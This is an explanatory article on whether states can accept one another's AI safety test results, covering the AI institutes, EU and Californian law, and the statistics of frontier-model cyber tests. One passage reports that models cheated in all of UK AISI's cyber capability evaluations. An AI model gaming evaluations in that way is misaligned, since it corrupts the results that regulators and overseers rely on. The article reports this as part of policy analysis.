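# Mutual recognition of AI safety test results between jurisdictions

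## What it means for one state to accept another's AI test results

Mutual recognition of AI safety test results means that states accept one another's assessments of an AI model as sufficient for their own legal requirements. Trade law has used the idea for decades. For example, two countries may agree that a laboratory in either country can test telephone equipment for sale in both. For AI, mutual recognition is still mostly a proposal.

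The tests concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A few companies build them and sell the same model in many countries. Governments fear that such a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon. In November 2023 the UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. By the following autumn, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) had counted seven jurisdictions with roughly this kind of body. Several governments can therefore test the same model for much the same risks, and an official in one jurisdiction may have to decide how to use a test report from another.

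### From a legal requirement to a decision

Suppose a developer in state A wants to offer a model in state B, where the law forbids release until someone has assessed how much the model would help a person attack computer networks. Such laws usually set a threshold of capability, risk or computing power at which the duty applies. The EU's AI Act has one at 10^25 floating-point operations (computing steps in training), and almost all the developers with models above it were US companies, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from the Washington think tank CSIS.

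The next step is an evaluation, one or more tests that measure what the model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. The tester has the model attempt practice break-ins on a simulated network. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that ten institutes and offices agree testers should decide what they are evaluating for before they build the test, and choose accordingly between measuring best-case performance and performance in ordinary use. Results from a test of ordinary use may be of little help to a regulator worried about a determined attacker.

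The evaluation produces test data, which consists of the results and the conditions under which the tester obtained them. For example, the model might have completed 30 of 100 break-ins with certain tools and a certain number of attempts.

To get from a score of 30 break-ins out of 100 to a conclusion about risk, someone has to argue how the ability would lead to harm (testers call this argument a risk model), allow for safeguards, and decide how much risk is acceptable. If A sets its limit at 40 break-ins and B at 25, the same score passes in A and fails in B. CSIS considered this acceptable, since governments could use the same measure and still require different levels, as they do for cars and aircraft. The institutes have left open whether evaluations should use risk models at all, so a foreign report may not contain a risk conclusion for B to accept.

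Finally, B decides whether to allow the release, attach conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse. The word "assessment" covers everything from the evaluation to the judgement about risk.

A's work can replace B's at each of these points. A's institute could run the test that B's law prescribes. B could draw its own conclusions from A's test data, adopt A's conclusion about risk, or treat clearance in A as clearance in B. B could even accept A's requirement in place of its own if it finds that A's law protects people equally well. The later B steps in, the more A has already decided, including how much risk B's residents should bear. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators to be clear about which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next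 step. A foreign test was designed to inform another government's decision, or no particular decision.

### Five forms of acceptance

States can commit more or less firmly to accepting each other's test results. The hypothetical examples below run roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Form | Example | What B gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information: states share findings and promise nothing about their use | A's institute sends B its results on a new model's hacking ability, and B files them beside its own. | No legal power, though B must protect A's secrets |
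| Reliance: B uses A's assessment as an input and keeps the decision | B's institute skips its own hacking test, studies A's, and writes its own judgement. | First-hand knowledge of the test |
| Unilateral recognition: B treats A's assessment as sufficient and asks for nothing in return | B announces that a hacking assessment by A's institute meets B's testing rule. | Its own examination of the model, and any bargaining power it had over A |
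| Equivalence determination: B officially finds that A's rule or assessment achieves the same protection as its own | B's ministry studies A's testing law once and then counts every model that complies with it as compliant in B. | Its insistence on its own method, and usually a separate look at each model |
| Mutual recognition: A and B agree that each will treat the other's assessments as sufficient | Under a treaty, a hacking assessment by either institute satisfies the law of both states. | The freedom to demand its own test or to change its mind alone, except as the treaty allows |

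This order is only approximate. An equivalence determination can support either a one-sided or a mutual arrangement. How firmly B binds itself is also separate from how much of the assessment it leaves to A. A treaty that covers only test data may require B to give up less than a unilateral promise to accept A's risk conclusions, because B would still do its own reasoning about risk.

Many recognition agreements have a safeguard clause, which lets a state suspend recognition when it sees a risk. If the clause is broad, mutual recognition can come close to reliance in practice.

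### Who tests, and who can insist on it

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as dependent on developers' goodwill, and events that autumn showed how much that goodwill depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

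UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), by November 2026 CAISI had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of UK AISI's) and no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research. This makes recognition harder, because another state cannot accept results it never sees, and results shared only in private are hard to defend in public. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers.

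The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator as well as a tester. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI website, pointed out that the Office can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the AI Act. The essay treats the difference between the Office and institutes elsewhere as an obstacle to cooperation, because the Office has legal guarantees of access to models that the others may lack, and mismatched mandates can stop them from sharing data freely.

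All three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), together with bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The members founded it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and adds "measurement", which suits the group because its members have agreed far more about how to test AI than about what is safe.

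The other evaluators are private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms that have formed around UK AISI. Such firms can test only what a developer lets them test, unless a law requires the developer to give them access.

Compulsion also matters because recognition can only relieve a developer of a duty that exists. In the US, the White House and several leading companies agreed in autumn 2026 on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary document that points towards self-regulation. If the EU agreed to accept CAISI's assessments, it would lift a legal burden from American companies, but it is not obvious what the federal government could lift in exchange. This imbalance may be a bigger obstacle to *mutual* recognition than any technical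 disagreement about tests.

### What recognition would save, and what it might cost

The usual case for recognition begins with duplicated testing. CSIS argued that making companies prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. In 2024 this was largely a forecast, and CSIS's remedy, a common language for AI safety, is milder than recognition. Still, if ten institutes each wanted two weeks with an unreleased model, one after another, the developer would wait twenty weeks. If they all tested at once, the developer would have to secure and support ten sets of access. The White House's reported request in September amounted to having two testers go one after the other.

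Skilled testers are scarce too. Institutes compete for engineers with companies that can pay far more, and according to the essay on the OECD's website, some countries lack the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems. The essay suggests that countries might one day divide the work by region or subject. This would save effort only if each institute used the others' results, so the proposal assumes at least reliance.

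An opponent of recognition might fairly object that repeating a test is not always wasteful. Another team with different tools may catch something the original testers missed, and a state that stops testing may lose the people who can read a foreign report critically. The savings from recognition are clearest when the second test would have nearly duplicated the first.

The main worry, though, is who answers for a mistake. Suppose B accepts A's conclusion that the imaginary model is safe to release, and a criminal then uses it to shut down B's hospitals. B's minister has to explain this to B's parliament and can say only that A's institute saw no problem. Nobody in B elected A's officials, B's parliament cannot summon them, and they may never have considered B's hospitals. Even a careful test can miss what matters locally. According to UK AISI's summary, the Network's members agree that evaluators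 should look at different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system.

Supporters reply that the minister will have to answer for the model anyway, and that a state with no testers of its own might otherwise be taking the developer's word. They add that a minister can defend choosing a foreign assessor, checking its work and keeping the option to stop relying on it. This argument seems right for reliance, where B's officials still write the judgement themselves. It is much less convincing for a treaty that obliges B to adopt A's risk conclusions, and very weak if the treaty has no safeguard clause.

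### The position in December 2026

By December 2026, news coverage had reported no binding arrangement between governments to accept each other's frontier model evaluations. One could still exist in a trade agreement or an unpublished understanding between security services. The arrangements governments have announced mostly involve exchanging information, with some joint work on methods.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' founding *Mission Statement* (2024) commits members to little. It says their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". Members also planned shared approaches to interpreting tests, but none undertook to accept another's results. The Network has since focused on testing methods, and in July 2026 UK AISI announced its first best-practice guidance, which covers elicitation, record-keeping,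 and the model settings and scoring rules that testers need to match for comparable results. B could hardly use A's 30 out of 100 without that sort of information, so the guidance is useful groundwork for recognition, whether or not the members intend it as such.

The nearest thing to recognition is probably an October 2026 agreement between Britain and Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for regular exchanges on capabilities and evaluation methods, and the two governments will explore "coordinated evaluation activities". They also plan interoperable standards to "enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". That recognition would apply to security practices, and neither government has agreed to treat the other's test results as sufficient.

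Wider declarations go further but are not binding. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which urges mandatory testing before deployment, common standards and exploring a new institution under the UN, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed in November. Its signatories intend to build a public repository of non-sensitive information from risk assessments, in a standard format that would let readers compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The repository would be useful to a state that wanted to rely on foreign assessments, but the plan does not oblige any state to do so. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration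 on AI safety and security* lists six governments behind the declaration, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta did not join, and neither the US nor China has endorsed either document.

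## Which parts of a foreign assessment can be accepted: test data or risk conclusions

Accepting foreign test data means believing that a particular model behaved as reported under the recorded conditions. An official who doubts this can ask for the logs or, with access to the model, have someone repeat the test.

A risk conclusion also depends on who might misuse the model and against what, the threshold chosen, a view of the safeguards, and a tolerance for risk. States can reasonably differ on all of these. A country whose electricity companies run old, poorly defended networks has more to fear from a model with mediocre hacking ability than a country with well-defended networks. Repeating the test would not settle that difference, because the two countries may already agree on the results.

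People have already disagreed in this way about Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Anthropic thought the model dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. They relied on the benchmark scores but disputed what those scores implied about real-world danger.

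Chemical regulators have treated test data and risk conclusions separately for more than forty years. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) binds the OECD's members, most of them wealthy countries, and some non-members that have joined the scheme. If a laboratory in one of these countries follows the OECD's test guidelines and rules of good laboratory practice, the other governments must accept its study. How each government interprets the results is "its own prerogative", and each also decides what data it requires. Governments don't have to agree on which chemicals are too dangerous to sell, so two of them can accept the same toxicity study and one can still ban the chemical while the other allows it. The scheme covers more than 160 test methods, and a 2019 estimate put the savings to governments and industry at over 309 million euros a year.

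### What the AI institutes have been willing to conclude

The first AI institutes began with a similar division between testing systems and judging whether they were safe. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any AI system as "safe" and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards worked. A few months later, the trade association techUK (2024) similarly described the tests as early warnings of harm and said that developers would still decide what to release.

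The British and American institutes were more explicit in December 2024, when they reported on OpenAI's o1 model. They told readers not to treat their results or conclusions as an indication that any system was "safe or appropriate for release" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024; US AISI is now CAISI). A foreign regulator who treated the report as a clearance would therefore have been accepting a conclusion that neither institute had drawn. The institutes had tested an early version for a limited period, in three subject areas, without the full set of safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. They also had not examined other information needed to judge how large or likely a risk was.

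It is less certain that both institutes would say the same today. The 2023 paper came from a previous British government. The present government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's findings inform policy and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which still leaves those decisions with the companies. UK AISI's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview neither repeats the disclaimer nor approves the model. In the US, CAISI used its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to measure the model's capability and how far it lagged behind others. Both institutes' practice seems to fit the old position, but an official who wants to build a legal scheme on it should probably get it confirmed in writing.

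The closest thing to a counterexample is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, about an earlier set of DeepSeek models. "Risks" is a judgement, and NIST also criticised the models for lagging behind American ones in cost and adoption, which have little to do with safety. Another state could use CAISI's scores from that evaluation without accepting the headline's conclusion.

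### Three successes in ten attempts

Two states could accept the same data from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview and still reach different conclusions about risk. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take humans about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

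Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a better result. The simulation was easier than many real networks, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had a way in, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

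Suppose two states, A and B, both trust these results completely. State A restricts any model that completes the attack even once, while State B restricts a model only if its chance of completing the attack is above 50%.

Mythos Preview is over A's threshold, so A's official can stop there. B's official has to estimate the model's underlying success rate, and ten attempts are a small sample for that. For three successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Roughly, these are the success rates that are consistent with the result, if each attempt was independent of the others. B's threshold of 50% lies inside the interval, so B's official can't tell whether the model is over it.

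The observed rate of 30% is well under 50%, but a model that really succeeded half the time would still succeed three times or fewer in about one in six sets of ten attempts. If the test is meant to protect a country's networks, B's official would be accepting a large chance of error by relying on the observed rate.

B could accept every number from the first test and still ask for more runs. If Mythos Preview kept succeeding at the same rate, another 20 attempts would bring the total to 9 in 30 and narrow the interval to between 15% and 49%, with the upper end just under B's threshold. Those attempts could use up to two billion tokens, and whoever ran them would need access to the same version of the model.

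B has an easier case in a later test. In July 2026 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished the same 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Ten attempts are enough for B here, because the whole interval for the success rate lies below 50%.

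| Result | Exact 95% interval | State A: any success | State B: above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Over the threshold | Cannot tell |
| Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | Over the threshold | Under the threshold |
| Imagined follow-up on Mythos Preview, 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% | Over the threshold | Under the threshold |

B could not have worked this out from the institutes' written conclusions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the joint assessment as finding Kimi K3 capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". UK AISI had described Mythos Preview in almost the same words. The description is accurate for both models, since each completed the attack at least once. That is enough for A, but B needs to know how many times each model attempted the attack and how many times it succeeded.

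A's rule also has a problem, because the result depends on how long the tester keeps trying. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only a 27% chance in three. Ten failures would still be compatible with a success rate of 30%. Before A accepts foreign data under an "any success" rule, it should set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum budget. Otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by choosing a country with short, low-budget tests. UK AISI itself has said that people should always interpret a model's cyber risk in light of the test's computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

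### Why differing thresholds are an obstacle

More attempts help B when A and B count the same thing, but often they will not. Mythos Preview scores 30% if a state counts completed attacks and 69% if it counts completed steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in UK AISI's comparison, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, which would put it exactly at a 50% threshold for steps, but it never finished the attack, so it would score zero if a state counted completed attacks.

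In the o1 report, the American testers gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks. It solved 45% of the tasks at least once, but its success rate across all the attempts was 35%. If two states had each set a limit of 40%, one using the first measure and the other using the second, they would have reached opposite conclusions from the same 400 attempts. US AISI and UK AISI published both figures. If they had published only the first, a state that used the second could not have calculated it.

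Testers also decide when to stop based on what they need to know. The AI Security Institute has released a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. How much precision is enough depends on the decision. A tester working only for State A could reasonably stop at the first success, perhaps after two attempts, but the report would be almost useless to B for estimating whether the success rate is above 50%.

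Some gaps can only be filled by a different test. Suppose B's threshold concerns the risk that remains after the developer has added its safeguards. Results from a version without the full safeguards, such as the early o1, would not show whether the public version was over that threshold. Similarly, if B cares mainly about attacks on well-defended networks, more attempts at an undefended one would not fill the gap. The Mythos Preview report describes another example, a second simulation involving industrial control technology. The model failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so UK AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An official who accepted the failure as evidence that power stations were safe would be drawing a conclusion that the testers had specifically avoided.

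Approval laws could widen these gaps. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modelled on US aircraft certification, in which a regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. The resulting report would be very useful to that regulator, but a foreign regulator with a different list would have to search it for experiments that happened to address its own requirements. *Certified Safe* lists writing specific and comprehensive requirements as a major challenge, so two regulators working separately would be unlikely to produce the same list.

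Training-compute thresholds cause trouble at an earlier stage, because they determine whether a developer has a duty. Summaries of California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act usually put the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's 10^25. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model would have duties in the EU but not under either state law. California law would then produce no assessment for the EU AI Office to accept and impose no duty that a European assessment could satisfy. If the model used 2 × 10^26 operations, the developer would have duties in all three jurisdictions, and recognition could save it some work if those duties overlapped.

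Falling below a computing limit is also weak evidence of safety. Another major challenge listed in *Certified Safe* is that such limits may not separate safe models from dangerous ones. If B accepts A's finding that a model is below A's limit, B learns roughly how much computing went into the model but very little about what it can do.

States could remove some of these difficulties by adopting the same thresholds, but they have good reasons not to. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on cooperation between UK AISI and the EU AI Office, suggests that the two bodies align how they measure risk so that each can recognise the other's measurements. Each would still adapt its thresholds to domestic priorities and tolerance for risk, which the brief treats as a political matter. This division seems sensible, but it requires testers to report more than their own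 government needs, including the outcome of every attempt, the budget, and which safeguards were switched on.

### The case for accepting conclusions

Supporters of full recognition can fairly object that this is a lot of work for State B. A developer may want to release a model in dozens of countries on the same day, and each government that insists on interpreting the results itself could delay the release by weeks. A government without skilled testers may find a clear judgement from a competent institute more useful than a page of results. Full recognition would also spare developers from having to explain why the same evidence made a model acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another.

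Secrecy may be an even better argument for accepting risk conclusions. The UK government said in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. If State A tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it may be unable to share the questions or the model's answers. State B might then be able to get only A's conclusion.

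Accepting a foreign risk conclusion as well as the test data saves B less time than it might seem. Getting access to a model, building a test and running it are likely to take much of the time, and B avoids most of that by accepting the data alone. Comparing a result such as 3 in 10 with B's threshold is quick if the threshold is already written down. Working out a threat picture and assessing safeguards takes longer, but B can do much of this before any particular model arrives.

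Thurnherr and colleagues warn that fragmented rules increase the risk of regulatory arbitrage, where companies take advantage of the most lenient jurisdiction. A duty to accept foreign risk conclusions could make this worse, because a developer could take its model to the most lenient assessor in the group and every other member would have to accept the result. The OECD's experience with chemicals suggests that states can save a great deal without having to accept each other's conclusions. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, however, because chemical regulators had agreed on their test methods first, and AI testers have much less to build on.

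For secret tests, there might be a middle option between accepting A's data and accepting its risk conclusions. B could send its own threshold to A's institute and ask whether the model exceeds it. The institute would apply that threshold to the secret data and reply "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". B would be trusting A's competence and honesty but would not have to adopt A's tolerance for risk. This would work less well where B's threshold depends on local facts that A's testers do not know.

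Test data already contain many of the tester's judgements. UK AISI chose to start the simulated attacker inside the network, leave out the defenders and stop at 100 million tokens, and all of these choices reflect assumptions about the threat. Even counting successes can require judgement. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to decide which apparent successes are genuine. B therefore cannot avoid A's judgement entirely by accepting only data, even if another laboratory would get the same result. But if the testers have recorded their choices, B can object to the missing defenders and still use the rest. B can do much less with a bare statement that the risk is acceptable.

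For now, there are also few conclusions of this kind for B to accept. UK AISI and CAISI have published findings about what models can do, but the clearest statements of their role exclude judging whether a model is fit for release. A treaty that obliged B to adopt their release conclusions would have very little to apply to. The EU AI Office, which has a law to enforce, may produce more such conclusions.

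## Finding a legal basis: equivalence and deemed-compliance clauses

An official who trusts a foreign assessment may still have no power to accept it. If jurisdiction B's statute requires its own institute to test every frontier model before release, even a good test by jurisdiction A's institute does not meet that requirement.

How B can use A's test therefore depends largely on what B's statute requires. If the developer must publish a report on its testing, it can describe A's test there, and B doesn't need to recognise the result. If the developer must keep risk at an acceptable level, A's test is evidence, and B's regulator decides how much it proves. The hard case is a duty to have a particular body run the test. B then needs a clause that lets another body run it instead, and the official has to work out which bodies qualify, who approves them and which duty their work satisfies.

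Legislators usually establish equivalence through deemed compliance, where meeting one set of rules counts as meeting another. Under Article 17(4) of the EU's AI Act, a bank that builds a high-risk AI system can meet most of its duty to run a quality management system by following the governance rules in EU financial law. In Britain, the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers treat products that meet specified EU requirements as meeting the British ones. In both cases, it is clear which rules can substitute for which. Neither EU nor Californian law has a comparably clear provision for foreign tests of frontier models.

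### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the AI Act allows foreign assessors to do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that EU member states designate to check certain products before sale. The EU must have concluded an agreement with the assessor's home country. The assessor must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Authorisation is discretionary even where an agreement exists, and without one an assessor cannot qualify, however competent it is.

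Recital 127 refers to the EU's commitments under world trade law and favours mutual recognition of results from competent bodies wherever they are. It also encourages the EU to seek agreements for this purpose. The law firm Mishcon de Reya prints the recital beside the article in its online guide, *Article 39*.

None of this helps much with frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 39* shows the clause in Chapter III of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software for screening job applicants. General-purpose models fall under Chapter V, which gives notified bodies no role. The developer evaluates its model and the EU AI Office supervises, so there is no notified-body work on frontier models for UK AISI to take over. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article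 39.

Even for high-risk systems, the article has limited reach, because the Act lets developers check their own compliance for most of the sensitive uses it lists. Outside bodies matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification.

A frontier model can be part of a high-risk system. If a company built a medical device around one, an authorised foreign body might assess the device under Article 39. That assessment would establish whether the device met the rules in Chapter III, but not whether the model's developer had dealt with the risk of someone using the same model to attack a power grid.

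### Can a foreign institute be the external evaluator in the EU?

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. It does not restrict who may do the testing. A developer can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard. If it does neither, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

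Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the Commission, and it contains most of the detail. Companies that voluntarily sign the Code commit to fully assessing systemic risk at least before placing a model on the EU market. Under Appendix 3.5, they also commit to bringing in independent external evaluators as well as testing the model themselves. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for a model "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code, and one for a developer that cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator.

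UK AISI could probably be that evaluator. The rule's criteria are the evaluator's competence, security and independence from the developer, and it does not require the evaluator to be based in the EU or privately owned. Early plans also included public testers. The Decoder reported that the Code's first draft gave the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of independent testers.

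However, this falls short of recognition between states. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the AI Office later judges whether the developer has kept its commitments. A British government test would count on the same basis as a test by a private firm such as Apollo Research. The EU has not promised to accept UK AISI's future reports, and Britain has no reciprocal obligation.

The British test would also satisfy only part of the duty. The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. If UK AISI tested only the model's hacking ability, the developer would still need an external evaluator for the other three, or an exemption. A test that began after release would come too late for the first assessment. External evaluation supplements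 the developer's own tests, so using the British test would save the developer only the cost of a second outside evaluator.

The AI Office would not have to agree with the result either. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Office could accept that a qualified outsider had tested the model and still find the developer's view of the risk too optimistic. In some circumstances, Article 92 of the Act also allows the Office to evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. In the terms used earlier, the EU is relying on foreign test data but drawing its own conclusion about the risk.

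UK AISI might not welcome the role either, because the British government set it up without responsibility for release decisions. The official should ask the institute whether it agreed to act as an external evaluator under the Code or was testing the model only for its own government.

Several other passages of the Code look like recognition clauses at first sight:

- Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where those cover the Code's provisions. This lets common methods in but does not cover any institute's judgement about a particular model.
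- They need not repeat earlier assessments of a model that are still appropriate. The wording is not limited to assessments made for the EU, so a developer could fairly argue that it covers one made for another government. But the Act is concerned with risks that affect the EU's market and public, and an assessment of the danger to Australian hospitals may leave that out.
- If a developer can show that another method is at least as safe and more efficient, the method merits "consideration for wider adoption". That is encouragement, and it does not excuse the developer from anything.
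- Developers must take account of risk information from the international network of AI institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed the source for that purpose. The network's information can therefore affect which risks a developer examines, but it does not replace the examination.

The "similarly safe" exemption may matter more in practice than any of these, because it lets a developer reuse one model's assessment for another. Suppose UK AISI acts as external evaluator for a model, and six months later the developer releases a closely related one. If the developer can show that the new model is similarly safe, it may need no new external evaluation. One British test would then support two European releases, and any mistake in it would carry over to the second.

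Companies that have not signed, including Meta, can try to show compliance through alternative adequate means. They could give the Commission a file of foreign assessments and argue that together these meet Article 55's requirements. This is probably the route in the Act most open to foreign work on frontier models, because the Commission can consider any evidence. It is also the least predictable, since a developer cannot know in advance what the Commission will find adequate.

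### California's deemed-compliance clause

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework explaining how the developer takes account of national and international standards. The law does not require outside testing, so a developer can report work with UK AISI without any recognition clause, or report that no third party was involved.

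SB 53 contains a deemed-compliance clause, but it applies to incident reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it meets California's reporting duty to the extent that it does.

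The clause makes only federal incident reporting equivalent to Californian incident reporting. It does not cover evaluations, safety frameworks, the reports that accompany a release, or foreign law. A company that had already reported an incident to the EU AI Office would still have to report it to California.

The California clause is still better drafted than anything in the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. It specifies who decides (the Office of Emergency Services), by what standard, and what a developer must do to use it. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it has violated California law, so it cannot escape enforcement by switching. The Office must withdraw a designation when the conditions for it no longer hold. The clause also works with non-binding federal guidance, because the guidance becomes enforceable in California against any developer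 that opts in. That could be useful for frontier models, since much of what governments have agreed about testing is voluntary.

A legislature could adapt the same mechanism to foreign evaluations, but the standard would be harder to write. Reporting rules are easy to compare because each sets a deadline and a list of events, whereas two hacking tests can differ in budget, safeguards and much else.

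New York revised its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer could have used any equivalence clause in it to meet a legal duty. To rely on the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 as a basis for mutual recognition, one would need to check whether equivalence extends beyond incident reports and covers foreign rules as well as federal ones.

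The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is much stricter. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced systems without taking part. Because the duty is to participate, a foreign institute's report could inform the programme but would be a poor substitute for taking part. Other federal proposals would pre-empt state AI laws, which would remove the state duty altogether. Deemed compliance, which people sometimes confuse with pre-emption, keeps the duty and gives the developer another way to meet it.

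### Britain and Australia are still choosing

Britain has one of the best-known testing institutes but no frontier AI statute for a foreign test to satisfy. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of independent verification. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit deployment.

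The committee also insists that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That is hard to reconcile with adopting another country's conclusions about risk, but it still allows a clause accepting foreign test data. If the government does introduce a bill, someone will have to decide whether an external evaluation done for the EU counts as verification in Britain. Settling that in the bill would be much easier than arguing about it when a model is waiting for release.

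Australia is further along. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI companies operating in the country, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
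- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond as standards and rules change

The government published no draft bill. It has not yet defined a frontier AI company or explained what the evaluation duty will involve. It expects to give more detail by the end of 2026 and to introduce legislation in 2027.

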